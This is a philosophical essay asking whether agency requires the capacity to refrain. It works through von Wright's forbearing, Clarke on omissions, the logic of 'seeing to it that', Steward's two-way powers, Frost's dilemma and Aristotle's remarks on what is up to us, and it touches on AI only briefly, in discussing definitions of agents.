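# Does Agency Require the Capacity to Refrain?

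## The question and the terms it uses

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely having things happen to oneself. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the lower leg kicks out, but nobody would ordinarily say that the patient kicked. Suppose the same patient, back in the waiting room, hears a stranger insult her. She wants to answer and has a good answer ready, but she says nothing. She doesn't move, but her silence looks more like something she did than the reflex does.

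Some philosophers think the difference is that she held back an answer she could have given, but had no such control over her leg. They conclude that an agent must be able to refrain. To refrain is to not do something one could do, where not doing it is in some sense one's own choice. If they are right, anything that lacks this capacity is not an agent, however intelligent it is or however well it achieves its goals.

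### Three claims

People who hold this view do not all hold the same thing. At least three claims go under its name:

- The refraining claim: an agent must be able to refrain.
- The filter claim: an agent must have a process between stimulus and response that lets some prompted responses through and stops others, and must refrain by means of it.
- The deliberation claim: an agent must be able to weigh possible actions, including doing nothing, by reasons for and against them, and must be able to hold back on the strength of that weighing.

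Each of the three claims is stronger than the last. The refraining claim concerns what an agent can do and leaves open how. The filter claim adds a mechanism, and the deliberation claim adds that the mechanism must work with reasons. All three concern capacities, so an agent who never holds back, or who seldom stops to think, is not a counterexample as long as the agent has the relevant capacity.

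The philosopher Helen Steward defends the refraining claim in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*. A two-way power is one that its owner may exercise or not, and Steward's examples include the power to stand up or refrain from doing so at a given moment. *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives copper sulphate's power to dissolve as an example of a one-way power, because in the right conditions copper sulphate can do nothing else. At its most modest, the refraining claim makes the capacity to refrain a necessary condition of agency, which leaves room for further requirements. The "as" in Steward's title suggests something closer to a definition.

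Some versions of the filter claim go further. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, requires an agent to have boundaries that it will not trade off against any amount of other goods, and a capacity to suspend its own processing immediately when something threatens a boundary. Sarma holds that these conditions are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. In Sarma's example, an aircraft's instruments give contradictory readings in a storm. The autopilot keeps computing a course from them, while the human pilot stops because continuing is out of the question, without first working out that stopping has the higher expected value. Sarma grants that artificial systems often process far more data than a person can, but holds that this has no bearing on whether they are agents.

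The claim that the capacity to stop at a boundary is sufficient for agency is hard to accept as it stands. A household circuit breaker cuts the current the moment a limit is passed, but it weighs nothing against anything and is not an agent. Sarma's answer would have to be that the boundary must be a norm, meaning a standard of what one ought to do, and that an electrical limit is not one. That may be so, but then agency depends mostly on the idea of a norm and rather little on the capacity to stop. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a related but less ambitious device, a gate that determines whether a situation warrants a decision now. It separately sets a minimum for being an agent, which includes some appraisal of what the situation signifies. A thermostat fails that minimum because it only compares a temperature with a set value.

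*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) is a fair example of the deliberation claim. It calls model-based deliberation, which roughly means using an internal model of the world to compare possible courses of action, a hallmark of genuine agency. It treats its three conditions as requirements for agency in the sense it defends. But it also says that there may be no single correct notion of agency and that different fields may need different ones, so the conditions are necessary only under one conception. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) instead uses a similar ability, rationally assessing one's own beliefs, desires and intentions, to distinguish a higher grade of agent from agents that merely have such states and act on them.

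Grading seems safer, because much human action involves no noticeable deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the examples of driving a car and improvising jazz. A defender of the deliberation claim can reply that the driver and the musician could deliberate if they needed to. That reply works for them, but not for animals or infants that act and cannot deliberate at all, if any exist.

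### Delay, inhibition, filter, deliberation

Four different things can come between a stimulus and a response, and ordinary talk of "pausing" covers them all.

A delay is an interval in which nothing that happens affects whether the response occurs. Even the knee jerk has one, since nerve signals take time to reach the spinal cord and return. If the insulted woman is on a bad telephone line, her retort still reaches the stranger, two seconds late.

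Inhibition is the blocking of a response that something has already prompted, whatever does the blocking. If a woman opens her mouth to answer and a coughing fit stops her, or a friend claps a hand over her mouth, her answer is inhibited. She has not refrained from answering, because she did not choose to stay silent.

A filter lets some prompted responses through and stops others, depending on some difference between the responses or between the situations. A mail server that holds back messages containing obscenities and delivers the rest is a filter. A filter inhibits whenever it stops a response, but plenty of inhibition involves no filter. The coughing fit, for example, was not a filter, because it would have stopped a compliment too.

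Deliberation is weighing the reasons for and against possible actions, including doing nothing. The woman considers that the stranger is drunk, that her retort is a good one, and that she will have to sit across from him for another half hour. Such weighing can work as a filter, but people also deliberate when nothing has prompted a response, for instance about where to live next year. A filter can also operate without deliberation, as in someone so polite that they never come close to giving a rude answer.

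Some of the literature draws these distinctions differently. Sarma contrasts true suspension with a system that "may delay output when confidence scores fall below a threshold". If the output still comes later, the system has only delayed it. But if a low score can cancel the output, the system has a filter, and Sarma's objection must be that it is the wrong kind of filter. According to the description of the Open Book Publishers volume *Agency: Moral Identity and Free Will*, inhibition in early organisms developed into the power to deliberate and choose one's responses. That origin would explain why inhibition and deliberation are easy to confuse, but it would not make them the same.

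### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that earlier conditions and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If it is true, the state of the world last week, together with the laws, already fixed that the woman would keep quiet. An incompatibilist about the power to answer says that in that case she could not have answered, since she would have needed a different past or different laws. A compatibilist says that she still could have, perhaps because her voice worked and she would have answered if she had judged it worth the trouble. Compatibilism and incompatibilism are views about whether a given power can exist if determinism is true, so a philosopher may be a compatibilist about one power and an incompatibilist about another. Neither view implies that determinism is true or that it is false.

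The choice matters for the refraining claim because anyone who accepts the claim and is also an incompatibilist about refraining must say that a deterministic world would contain no agents. A filter, considered only as a mechanism, does not raise this difficulty, because a deterministic machine can let some signals through and stop others.

Many discussions avoid the drastic conclusion by distinguishing agency from free will. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines free will as requiring intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. Because alternative possibilities are a separate requirement from agency, the definition allows for an agent that never has any. The claim that agency requires the capacity to refrain rules this out, since it implies that anything that could not have refrained was not an agent.

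### Two rivals

The main rival philosophical view, from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, explains action through intentional action, without mentioning holding back. Suppose you turn on the light and, without knowing it, alert a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something you did, because the same event was intentional under another description, "turning on the light". Davidson added a causal theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory. On this theory, something is an intentional action if it is caused in the right way by mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, that make sense of it from the agent's point of view.

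This account can explain why the patient's kick was not an action without appealing to the capacity to refrain. None of her beliefs or desires caused the kick, whereas her silence came from her judgement about the stranger and the half hour ahead. The contrast between the two therefore does not by itself support the refraining claim, even though it is natural to describe her silence as refraining. Supporting that claim requires a case in which the right states cause the behaviour but agency is absent.

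Davidson describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of another man on his rope, and forms the intention to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so badly that his hands slacken. So his intention caused what he intended, yet he did not act. Defenders of the standard theory have to say that the intention caused this in the wrong way, and explaining what makes a way wrong has been the theory's most persistent problem. Someone who thinks agency requires the capacity to refrain can say that the climber did not act because, once he lost his nerve, he could not have held on. But this inability might accompany the failure to act without explaining it, since an action might have the right kind of cause and still be impossible to withhold.

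David Velleman objected more broadly that a person can disown the desires that move her, and that she then does not seem to take part in the behaviour they cause. Alfred Mele replied that she does take part, only defectively, and that a theory of action need not also be a theory of action at its best. One could reply in the same way to the claim that agency requires the capacity to refrain. Perhaps the ability to hold back is a mark of self-controlled agency, and a creature without it is still an agent, but of a poorer sort.

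The other rival comes from engineering and is much more permissive. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* cites a textbook definition on which an agent is roughly anything one can regard as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. That includes thermostats and, seemingly, the reflex circuit in the knee, which registers a stretch and moves the leg. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) acknowledges that the AI community's conditions for agency are generally much looser than those for human agency. Biology also has permissive uses, but they draw the line elsewhere. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, count bacteria as minimal agents because they regulate their interactions with the environment and keep themselves alive through metabolism. No current artificial system meets that standard.

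An engineer who calls a thermostat an agent only to sort the parts of a design does not contradict Steward. A real disagreement arises when someone draws a further conclusion from the label, such as that the thermostat is answerable for what it does. Sarma objects to that inference.

### The "space" between stimulus and response

Outside philosophy, the idea that holding back is what makes us agents is best known from the saying "Between stimulus and response, there is a space." The saying goes on to claim that our freedom and power to choose a response lie in that space, and that our growth and happiness lie in the response. People usually credit it to Viktor Frankl, the Austrian psychiatrist and concentration camp survivor. For example, NHS Grampian's *Guided Journaling questions for week commencing 7th Feb* (2022) credits him in an exercise.

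The Viktor Frankl Institute's *Alleged quote* traces the attribution to Stephen Covey, the American writer on management. Covey told the story in his foreword to Pattakos's *Prisoners of our Thoughts*, whose preface is dated August 2004, and Pattakos and Dundon kept the foreword in their 2017 edition. While on a writing sabbatical in Hawaii, Covey was wandering through the stacks of a university library when he picked up a book and read the three lines, which seemed to him to reaffirm Frankl's teaching. He did not note the author, and when he went back to look on a later trip, the library building was gone.

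Frankl did write something similar. Popova (2017), in *Existential Psychologist Rollo May on Freedom and the Significance of the Pause*, quotes his remark that the last freedom, which nobody can take from a man, is to choose his attitude in any given circumstances. The remark does not mention an interval, and it concerns attitudes, which a prisoner may still choose when he can make hardly any outward response.

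The American psychologist Rollo May came closer to the wording in *Freedom and Destiny* (1981), where he defined freedom as the capacity to pause amid stimuli from all directions and, in that pause, to favor one response over another. He called the pause "a space yet unfilled". The resemblance does not show that May was Covey's source, and neither Covey nor the Institute names a candidate for the lost book.

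May recognized that the length of the pause is "in principle, irrelevant". A lecturer about to call a noise "loud" may consider "deafening", "startling" and "overwhelming" and pick one in a fraction of a second. May wrote that our imaginings, reflections, considerations and ponderings come between stimulus and response, but this list does not explain how any of them stops one response and lets another through. The saying that Covey found explains even less. It places a power to choose in the space between stimulus and response but does not specify whether that power consists in a rule, a habit, the weighing of reasons or something that no mechanism could supply.

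Gendlin (1967), in *Review of the book Psychology and the human dilemma*, had already made this objection to an earlier book in which May also described throwing one's weight behind one response among several. "But which alternatives?" Gendlin asked, and by what values does one choose among them? May stressed the act of valuing over the values themselves, which to Gendlin was a little like saying that it does not matter what values one has. Gendlin suggested that we are the values with which we identify, and that freedom is the difficult work of taking what we already are and feel and working with it until it becomes something further. If so, the space was never empty, because the person who pauses brings into it everything she already cares about.

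## Refraining and merely not acting

### Four conditions

A person at her desk is not flying at the speed of light, but she isn't refraining from it either, since she couldn't do it if she wanted to. Refraining from something therefore requires being able to do it, as well as not doing it.

In *Act and Ability* (1963), Georg Henrik von Wright called this combination "forbearing". An agent forbears to do a thing on some occasion if and only if he can do it and does not. The occasion must offer an opportunity. Someone who knows how to close windows cannot close one that is already shut, and so cannot forbear to close it. In *Agency and Two-way Powers*, Alvarez (2013) adopts Anthony Kenny's distinction between an ability, which is internal to the agent, and an opportunity, which is external.

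Suppose a thief walks past a guard who has fallen asleep at a gate. The guard knows how to challenge people and the thief is within earshot, so on von Wright's definition the guard forbears to challenge him, but surely he doesn't refrain from doing so. The same problem arises with people who are awake, so it doesn't help to answer that a sleeping man cannot challenge anybody. In *Negative Agency*, the philosopher Randolph Clarke describes someone who means to stop for milk on the way home and forgets. She doesn't refrain from buying the milk, although she could have bought it.

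Von Wright knew that his definition was weak and listed stronger ones. The next strongest requires the agent to know that he can perform the action on that occasion. This excludes the guard, who doesn't know about the thief. It is less clear that it excludes the forgetful driver, who would have said at once, if asked, that she could stop at the shop. She just wasn't thinking of the milk as she drove past. So a third condition is that the action be a live option for the agent.

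An option can be live without the agent having it in mind the whole time. Clarke has refrained from smoking for twenty years, but is never tempted now and has been asleep for much of that time. Someone can also skip a conference without being aware, on the day, that she is missing it. In such cases the option was live earlier, when the person settled the matter. Buying milk was also a live option for the driver when she made her plan, but unlike the others, she settled on doing it.

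This points to a fourth condition, that the agent leave the thing undone by choice. A bidder at an auction may still be making up his mind when the hammer falls. He could have bid and was thinking only about whether to, but the auction ended before he decided. Failed attempts also show the need for this condition. If someone tries to open a lock that she can normally open but fails this time, von Wright counts her as having forborne to open it, though he admits that "failing to do" may be closer to ordinary usage.

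Someone refrains from doing something if she has the ability and opportunity to do it, sees it as a live option, and, by choice, doesn't do it. She may lose the ability before the time comes to act. By the morning of the conference, for example, it may be too late to get there. So Mossel, in *Negative actions* (2009), requires only that the person has, or once had, the power to do the thing in question.

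The choice to refrain can be very slight. Clarke points out that a walker who sees a snake on the path may at once intend, without having decided anything, not to take another step. Alvarez says that when someone pointedly doesn't greet an acquaintance, the decision may simply consist in not greeting him. Refraining doesn't require temptation either. Von Wright reserved temptation for his strongest grade of forbearing, also called "abstaining".

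But the choice has to work in the right way. Suppose a woman's choice not to answer an insult brings on a sudden attack of narcolepsy. Her choice causes her silence, but she has lost control over whether she speaks. Clarke excludes such cases by requiring that the intention prevent the action without undermining the agent's control. The case resembles Davidson's climber, except that it involves not acting, and it is no easier here to say in general what "the right way" is.

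Suppose a dog has learned to leave a treat alone until its owner gives a signal. It sees the treat and is able to eat it. If choosing required the thought "I will not eat this yet", the dog would probably fail the fourth condition, but so might the walker with the snake. If it is enough that the dog's own control over its behavior keeps it from eating while it still could, the dog refrains. The dog strains toward the treat and sometimes gives in, so this seems a more natural description than a sceptic's. The sceptic may suspect that training has only changed the trigger for eating, from the sight of the treat to the signal, so that the dog has nothing to hold back.

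The stronger definition also keeps the refraining claim from being trivial. Von Wright held that an agent who can do something can also forbear from doing it, and that forbearing takes no special know-how. Both points are plausible for his weak notion of forbearing but doubtful for the stronger one, because a puppy can eat a treat long before it can wait for one.

### The locked room and the sharks

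John Locke imagined a sleeping man whom others carry into a room with someone he longs to see. They lock him in, and when he wakes he is glad of the company and stays willingly, not knowing that he can't leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, Locke concludes that the man stays voluntarily but is not free with respect to leaving.

The man chooses not to leave, but on the definition above he doesn't refrain from leaving, since he has no opportunity to leave. Locke would say that he "forbears" to leave, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Locke used this word for any inaction, voluntary or not.

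This is less harsh than it sounds, because Locke's man does refrain from trying the door. Von Wright discusses a similar case, in which a swimmer is on the bank of a river that is in fact too wide for him. He can't forbear to swim across it. But if he isn't sure that he would fail, he can try, and so he can forbear to try by staying on the bank. From the outside, the two forbearances would look the same.

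Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, describes a case devised by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. John is walking on a beach when he notices a child in trouble in the sea. He thinks she will die without his help, but he can't be bothered to help, and he watches her drown. He doesn't know that sharks between the shore and the child would have eaten him before he reached her. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that John isn't responsible for not saving the child. Clarke agrees, but adds that John may well be responsible for deciding not to bother and for not trying. In the terms used here, John refrained from trying to save the child, but he didn't refrain from saving her.

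Clarke has a similar view of omissions. According to Nelkin and Rickless's review of his book *Omissions* (2014), he holds that a man who forgot to drive to the shop, but whose car battery was dead anyway, failed to go but did not omit to go.

The ability condition survives these cases if we specify carefully what the person refrained from. The sharks and the lock limit what John and Locke's man can bring about, but they don't make either of them less of an agent. A sensible version of the refraining claim should therefore concern what agents try to do or directly do, not results that depend on luck.

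An opponent can still use the locked room as a counterexample. The man stays voluntarily and could not have done otherwise, so perhaps his staying is an action he had no power to withhold. A defender will reply that he could have tried the door. The defender cannot give this reply in Harry Frankfurt's cases, where a hidden observer stands ready to block even the attempt.

### Is refraining itself an action?

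Refraining is sometimes clearly an action. A mime who stands frozen on the pavement is constantly adjusting her muscles, and Clarke thinks that her not moving is the same thing as her holding still, described negatively. Bruce Vermazen, who defended the idea of negative acts, also described what he called displacement refraining, in which a person does one thing to keep herself from doing another. For example, someone who doesn't trust herself near a box of chocolates may shove her hands into her pockets.

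But suppose she does trust herself, and her arms just stay at her sides. Michael Smith argues that here too her refraining is a bodily movement, in a broad sense that includes keeping still, because the only way to keep her arm from moving toward the box is to make sure that it is somewhere else. Clarke replies that gravity is enough to keep both her arms and the chocolates where they are. She could move either, so the position of both is under her control, but she isn't doing anything to keep either in place. Her decision can't be the refraining either, since she might decide against a chocolate and then change her mind.

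Clarke concludes that in many cases of refraining, no thing exists that is the refraining. In *Absence of action* (2012), he supports a similar view of omissions by comparing their properties with those of whatever the person did instead. In one example, Al forgets that he was going to walk with Tom and goes jogging with Sue. His jogging may be speedy, but it makes no sense to call his not walking with Tom speedy, so the two can't be the same thing. Clarke also argues that a child's holding still may be difficult while her not leaping and shouting isn't, so the two must be distinct. Nelkin and Rickless see a problem with this style of argument, because if her not leaping is literally nothing, it is hard to see how it can have or lack any property, including difficulty.

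Mossel holds the opposite view, that negative actions are actions, because we cause negative facts in performing them. On this view, refraining may require effort, but the effort is never part of the refraining. Alvarez reserves "action" for causing a change, which rules out not-doings, though she admits that this is partly a choice of terminology. She still counts not greeting someone as a manifestation of agency when it manifests a choice. When someone forgets to feed a hamster, she thinks it is unclear whether not feeding it is an instance of agency at all.

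Alvarez's position is enough for the refraining claim, which requires that agents be able to leave things undone by choice. They can have this ability whether or not leaving something undone is an event. Clarke's view is a bigger problem for the standard theory of action, which identifies actions by their causes. If Clarke is right, then in many cases of refraining there is nothing for the person's beliefs and desires to have caused.

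### The logic of "seeing to it that"

Logicians can study refraining without first settling what kind of thing it is. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, complains that philosophers who treat actions as events explain sentences such as "Jones buttered the toast" but neglect longer ones that contain them, such as "Jones refrained from buttering the toast". He observes that sentences, unlike events, have negations. The logic he helped develop therefore applies an operator, "sees to it that" (or "stit"), to whole sentences.

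The logic represents time as a branching tree. Several possible courses of events, or histories, may pass through a single moment. An agent's choices at that moment divide these histories into groups. By choosing, the agent settles which group contains the actual history, but not which history in that group is the actual one.

John Horty and Nuel Belnap, in *The deliberative stit* (1995), give the version of the operator that matters most here. At a given moment and on a given history, [a dstit: A] is true, meaning that the agent a deliberately sees to it that A, if two conditions hold:

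1. A is true on every history in the choice that a makes.
2. A is false on at least one history that passes through the moment.

Refraining from seeing to it that A means seeing to it that one does not do so, written [a dstit: not [a dstit: A]]. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* describes an analysis of this form as widely endorsed.

The woman in the waiting room can either answer the insult or keep silent. Whichever she chooses, it may or may not rain, so there are four possible histories.

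| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her choice | answer | answer | silence | silence |
| She answers | true | true | false | false |
| She sees to it that she answers | true | true | false | false |
| She refrains from answering | false | false | true | true |
| It rains | true | false | true | false |
| She sees to it that it rains | false | false | false | false |
| She refrains from making it rain | false | false | false | false |

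On h1 she sees to it that she answers, because she answers on both histories in her choice and fails to answer on h3. On h3 she refrains from answering, because "She does not see to it that she answers" is true on both histories in her choice of silence and false on h1. Neither choice determines whether it rains, so on all four histories she doesn't see to it that it rains. The second condition therefore fails, and she doesn't count as refraining from making it rain.

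The first of three results is that refraining from something is the same as not doing it while being able to do it. Whether the woman sees to it that A depends only on which choice she makes and which histories pass through the moment. So if she doesn't see to it that A on one history in her choice, she doesn't on any of them, and "she does not see to it that A" automatically meets the first condition. It meets the second if and only if she sees to it that A on some other history, which is what being able to do it means in this logic.

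The second result is that refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing. By the first result, someone who refrains from refraining is able to refrain but doesn't. Anyone able to refrain is also able to do the thing, and anyone who is able to do it and doesn't is refraining. So she is doing it. Conversely, suppose she sees to it that A. Then she isn't refraining, and by the second condition there is a history on which A is false. On that history she could see to it that A but doesn't, so she refrains. She is therefore able to refrain but isn't refraining, which by the first result means that she refrains from refraining. In Belnap and Michael Perloff's earlier stit theory, this equivalence was only a conjecture. According to the published summary of Xu's *Doing and refraining from refraining* (1994), it holds there if no agent makes infinitely many choices in a finite time.

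This result helps anyone who thinks both that refraining is an action and that every action requires the capacity to refrain from it. Together, these views seem to require a capacity to refrain from refraining, then a capacity to refrain from that, and so on. In the logic, every step in this series reduces to either doing the thing or not doing it.

The third result, which already appeared in the proof, is that an agent who can do something can also refrain from it. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9*, a set of course notes, calls this an Aristotelian principle. The result follows entirely from the second condition in the definition of the operator, so it is not the proof of the refraining claim that it appears to be. If A is true throughout the agent's present choice, any history on which A is false must belong to a different choice that she could have made instead, so the second condition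 guarantees an alternative to everything she does.

The Chellas operator keeps only the first condition. It is named after Brian Chellas, whose 1969 logic of agency was, in Belnap's view, the first with an explicit semantics. If it rains on all four histories, then under this operator the woman sees to it that it rains, whatever she chooses. She therefore refrains on none of them, and the third result no longer holds. The formula for refraining also no longer distinguishes refraining from merely not acting, because "she sees to it that she does not see to it" now follows from "she does not see to it".

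It is odd to say that the woman sees to it that it rains when rain is inevitable. Ruhr University Bochum gives that oddity as a reason for adding the second condition, since an agent has no real choice about A if circumstances already made A necessary. But somebody who denies that agency requires the capacity to refrain could say that the claim is odd because nothing she does contributes to the rain. The logic can't settle which explanation is right, because it represents only which outcomes a choice guarantees and not what brings them about. If determinism is true and only one history passes through each moment, the second condition never holds and nobody deliberately sees to anything. To avoid this result, a compatibilist would have to let the histories represent what people have the ability to do, not what the past and the laws leave open.

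The logic also does not represent whether an option is live for the agent. The formula for refraining sounds active, but by the first result it is true in exactly the same cases as a formula for von Wright's weakest kind of forbearing. The driver who forgot the milk could have bought it and did not, so she counts as refraining.

Nelkin and Rickless give an example that shows another difference from the ordinary notion. Clara decides not to refrain from calling her brother, picks up the phone, gets distracted and doesn't call. They think she has arguably refrained from refraining without making the call, which the second result rules out. The definition with four conditions supports them. Clara didn't refrain from calling, because she never chose not to call. But she could have refrained, had that option in mind, and chose against it. The logic can't represent her case because it doesn't separate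 choosing to do something from doing it.

Giving the driver only one choice as she passes the shop, on the grounds that driving on was her only live option, does not repair the milk case. She would no longer count as refraining, but she would also wrongly count as unable to buy the milk.

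## The power to act or not to act

Aristotle remarks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that wherever acting is in our power, not acting is too. A similar principle holds by definition in the logic of "seeing to it that", but Aristotle uses his to argue about blame. He had already concluded that virtuous actions are up to us. If not acting is up to us whenever acting is, then our failures to do the virtuous thing are also up to us, and therefore vice is up to us.

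Ian Campbell argues in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) that Aristotle's remark places both our actions and our omissions among the things caused by people, as opposed to nature, necessity or chance. On his reading, Aristotle isn't claiming that agents have one special power either to act or to refrain. The Greek phrase doesn't contain Aristotle's word for a power, and "up to us" is a closer translation than "in our power". One can accept this reading and hold almost any view about the powers people use, so philosophers who think that agency requires a two-way power need other arguments for it.

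### Why not two one-way powers?

In *Agency and Two-way Powers*, Alvarez claims that human agency always involves the exercise of a two-way power. She follows Kenny in distinguishing ability from opportunity, both of which are needed for something to be in a person's power. A cook who has it in her power to make an omelette this evening has the ability, which she keeps even on days when she doesn't cook, and the opportunity, which requires eggs, a pan and untied hands. Kenny warned against treating this as a distinction between conditions inside and outside the body, because illness, like prison, can stop someone from using an ability without removing it.

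Alvarez calls hearing a one-way power and cooking omelettes a two-way power. Both require an ability and suitable conditions. If a bell rings beside a person with good hearing in a quiet room, she hears it. If she doesn't, either her hearing has failed or the conditions weren't suitable. But a cook can have the skill and everything she needs in her kitchen and still not make an omelette.

Someone can have a two-way power and still fail when trying to exercise it, as when a good golfer misses an easy putt. The power also doesn't have to cover everything the agent brings about. Alvarez imagines someone who presses a button without knowing that this will start a war. The agent had no two-way power to start the war, but starting it was still something she did, because she did it by pressing a button that she could have left alone. The same is true of someone who unknowingly alerts a burglar by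 turning on a light.

Alvarez argues that the cook does not have two separate one-way powers, one to make the omelette and one to leave it unmade, because one-way powers operate whenever their conditions are met. If she had the ability and the opportunity for both at six o'clock, she would both make the omelette and not make it. Aristotle reasoned similarly about a doctor, whose knowledge enables him to produce either health or disease. If the presence of a patient were enough to set that knowledge to work, the doctor would produce both at once. Aristotle concluded that something else, desire or choice, must determine which one he produces.

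That conclusion also suggests a reply for someone who believes only in one-way powers: they can count wanting among the conditions under which a power operates. The cook's first power then operates when she has eggs and a pan and most wants an omelette, and her second when she has them and most wants to leave them alone. These two sets of conditions never hold together, so the powers never conflict. Alvarez's argument works only if what the agent wants is not a condition in the same way that having eggs is.

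Steward responds to this difficulty in *Agency as a Two-Way Power* by suggesting that desire need not be a separate state that must exist before an action can happen, in the way that a chemical reaction may need a certain temperature. In one sense of "want", saying that the cook wanted to make the omelette more than to do anything else available means only that she made it voluntarily. That may be right, but people also want things for hours before acting on them, and such wants seem much more like the eggs, which the cook must have before she can make the omelette.

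### Steward's settling argument

Steward's main argument, from her book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), starts somewhere else, with the thought that anyone who acts settles something. A man who gets up from his chair makes the world go one way when it could have gone another. If he stays put, he lets it go the other way. In outline:

1. To act is to settle something, which means determining, at the time of acting, whether events go one way or another.
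2. Nobody can settle what earlier events have already settled.
3. So when an agent acts, nothing earlier has settled whether that action will occur.
4. So an agent must be able to act or not act at that time, with all prior conditions held the same.

"All prior conditions" includes the agent's desires and the state of her brain, as well as external conditions such as the weather. If actions were the inevitable results of such conditions, Steward writes, they would be "a mere part of the maelstrom of mere happenings", and there would be no agents. She thus accepts a drastic conclusion that many discussions of free will try to avoid. Alvarez notes that one can also argue in the other direction that, since we know there are agents, determinism is false. In Alvarez's reading, Steward defends something like this and recognizes the awkward consequence that one could refute determinism without scientific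 investigation.

The argument doesn't require a sophisticated agent. Steward thinks that an animal settles things at every moment of its waking life by using or not using its capacities to move, and that evolution has probably given this ability to many species. Whether the animal moves is up to it in the weak sense that it can make certain things happen by moving and keep them from happening by not moving. It need not decide or deliberate, and people often don't either. Steward therefore rejects the deliberation claim. The argument doesn't rely on a filter either. A filter that always treated the same response in the same way under the same conditions would leave nothing open in her sense.

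Also, even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that an agent must be able not to act, which is less than being able to refrain. The driver who forgets the milk settles, by driving past the shop, that there will be none at home tonight. But she does not refrain from buying it, because buying it never crosses her mind. To show that agents must be able to refrain, Steward would have to add that anything able to settle whether it moves can also choose not to make a movement. That is easy to accept for a dog that waits for its treat, but harder to accept for a spider.

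A compatibilist will question the word "settle", which has a loose sense and a strict one. In the loose sense, a fallen tree settles whether a road is passable, because cars could have got through if it hadn't fallen. People settle things in this sense even if earlier events made it inevitable that they would. In the strict sense, a person settles a matter only if everything that happened earlier left it open. The second premise is true only in the strict sense. But in that sense the first premise requires every action to settle a matter that the whole past left open, and someone who thinks that agents could exist in a deterministic world has no reason to accept that.

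Steward replies that in such a world nothing would be left for anyone to do. This is persuasive in the case of the man in his chair, wondering whether to get up, but less so in the case of the woman in the waiting room, who kept quiet because she judged that a quarrel with a drunk wasn't worth it. If that judgement made her silence inevitable, it seems odd to conclude that she played no part in it.

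### Frost's dilemma

The philosopher Kim Frost thinks there is a more basic problem with the idea of a two-way power. His 2019 dilemma, which Steward quotes and tries to answer, assumes that we tell powers apart by what they are powers to do. If a single description covers every exercise of the supposed two-way power, the power is really one-way. For example, if refraining from crying is a special way of acting, then the power to cry or refrain is just the power to act. If no single description covers every exercise, we have a pair of one-way powers, one to cry and one to refrain from crying. In neither case do two-way powers distinguish agents from everything else.

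A power can have different kinds of exercise without being a two-way power. Frost points out that a person can cry on any day of the week without having a seven-way power. Buckareff gives a less artificial example in *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*. The roundness of a ball makes it roll on a hard, smooth surface and leave a dent in a soft one. These results are very different, yet roundness is a one-way power because the surface determines which occurs.

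Frost still believes in two-way powers, and thinks Aristotle's doctor shows what they are like. Someone who knows the steps that lead to health also knows, by reversing them, the steps that lead away from it. The same knowledge can therefore be used to heal or to harm, and the reasoning that connects the two makes it a single power. Baron-Schmitt and colleagues recall in *Introduction* (2026), which opens a special issue on two-way powers, that Plato had seen something similar in arithmetic, where only someone who knows the right answers can lie about them.

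To defend this account, Frost has to give up the principle that every exercise of a power consists in doing what it is properly a power to do. Medicine is first of all knowledge of how to heal, but a doctor who uses it to poison someone is exercising it too. Steward doubts that the account extends far beyond medicine, since it's hard to say what the reverse of knowing French would be.

Even if medical knowledge is a power both to heal and to harm, it does little to support the claim that agency requires the capacity to refrain. A doctor who puts down his bag and goes home neither heals nor harms, and it isn't his medical knowledge that enables him to go home. Campbell accordingly distinguishes powers for contraries, such as healing and harming, from powers for contradictories, such as healing and not healing. Refraining requires a power for contradictories. Frost seems content with this result,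 and argues in a paper for the same special issue that Aristotle's two-way powers consist in systematic knowledge and have little to do with freedom. Campbell doubts that even medicine has two opposed exercises in Frost's sense, because the doctor's knowledge by itself only lets him contemplate health or disease. To produce either, he must also want to.

Steward answers the dilemma differently. She accepts that agency has only one kind of exercise, which is acting. A singer exercises the power to sing only by singing, and when she keeps quiet she normally isn't exercising it. The power is "two-way" because someone who has both the power and the opportunity to use it may sing or not sing. There are exactly two possibilities because, for anything one can do, one either does it or doesn't. Steward adds that the singing is the singer's own action only because she need not have sung.

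Frost has suggested that "active power", a term from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, would be a better name for what Steward has in mind. That dispute is mostly about history, and Steward's second line of defence has more substance. She questions whether we can tell powers apart by what they are powers to do, because it is unclear when two things do the same thing. A doctor and a drug can both cure malaria, and a person and a fallen log can both dam a stream, but the doctor and the person may be using a different kind of power from the drug and the log. She applies the same thought to Frankfurt's cases.

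### What radium lacks

Radium seems to have a two-way power if a power is two-way whenever its owner may or may not exercise it under the same conditions. If physicists are right that some radioactive decay is random, a radium atom may or may not emit a particle at noon, and nothing about the atom or its surroundings determines which. In her 2012 book, Steward accepted that radium has two-way powers, but she now thinks this was a mistake.

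Her reason is that radium has a general power to emit particles but doesn't have the power to emit one at a particular time, such as noon. Water in a bowl has the power, at noon, to begin dissolving salt at noon, because it will do so if someone tips some in. Nobody can trigger an emission from radium in a similar way. If it happens to emit a particle at noon, this doesn't depend on any property it has at noon or on anything that then comes near it. The emission must have been possible at that moment, but it doesn't follow that the radium had the power to produce it then.

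This revision affects the settling argument. Steward still holds that radium can settle certain matters, so a capacity to settle things isn't enough for agency. The fourth line of the argument also doesn't automatically follow from the third, since there may be events that nothing earlier has settled but that nobody has the power to bring about or prevent.

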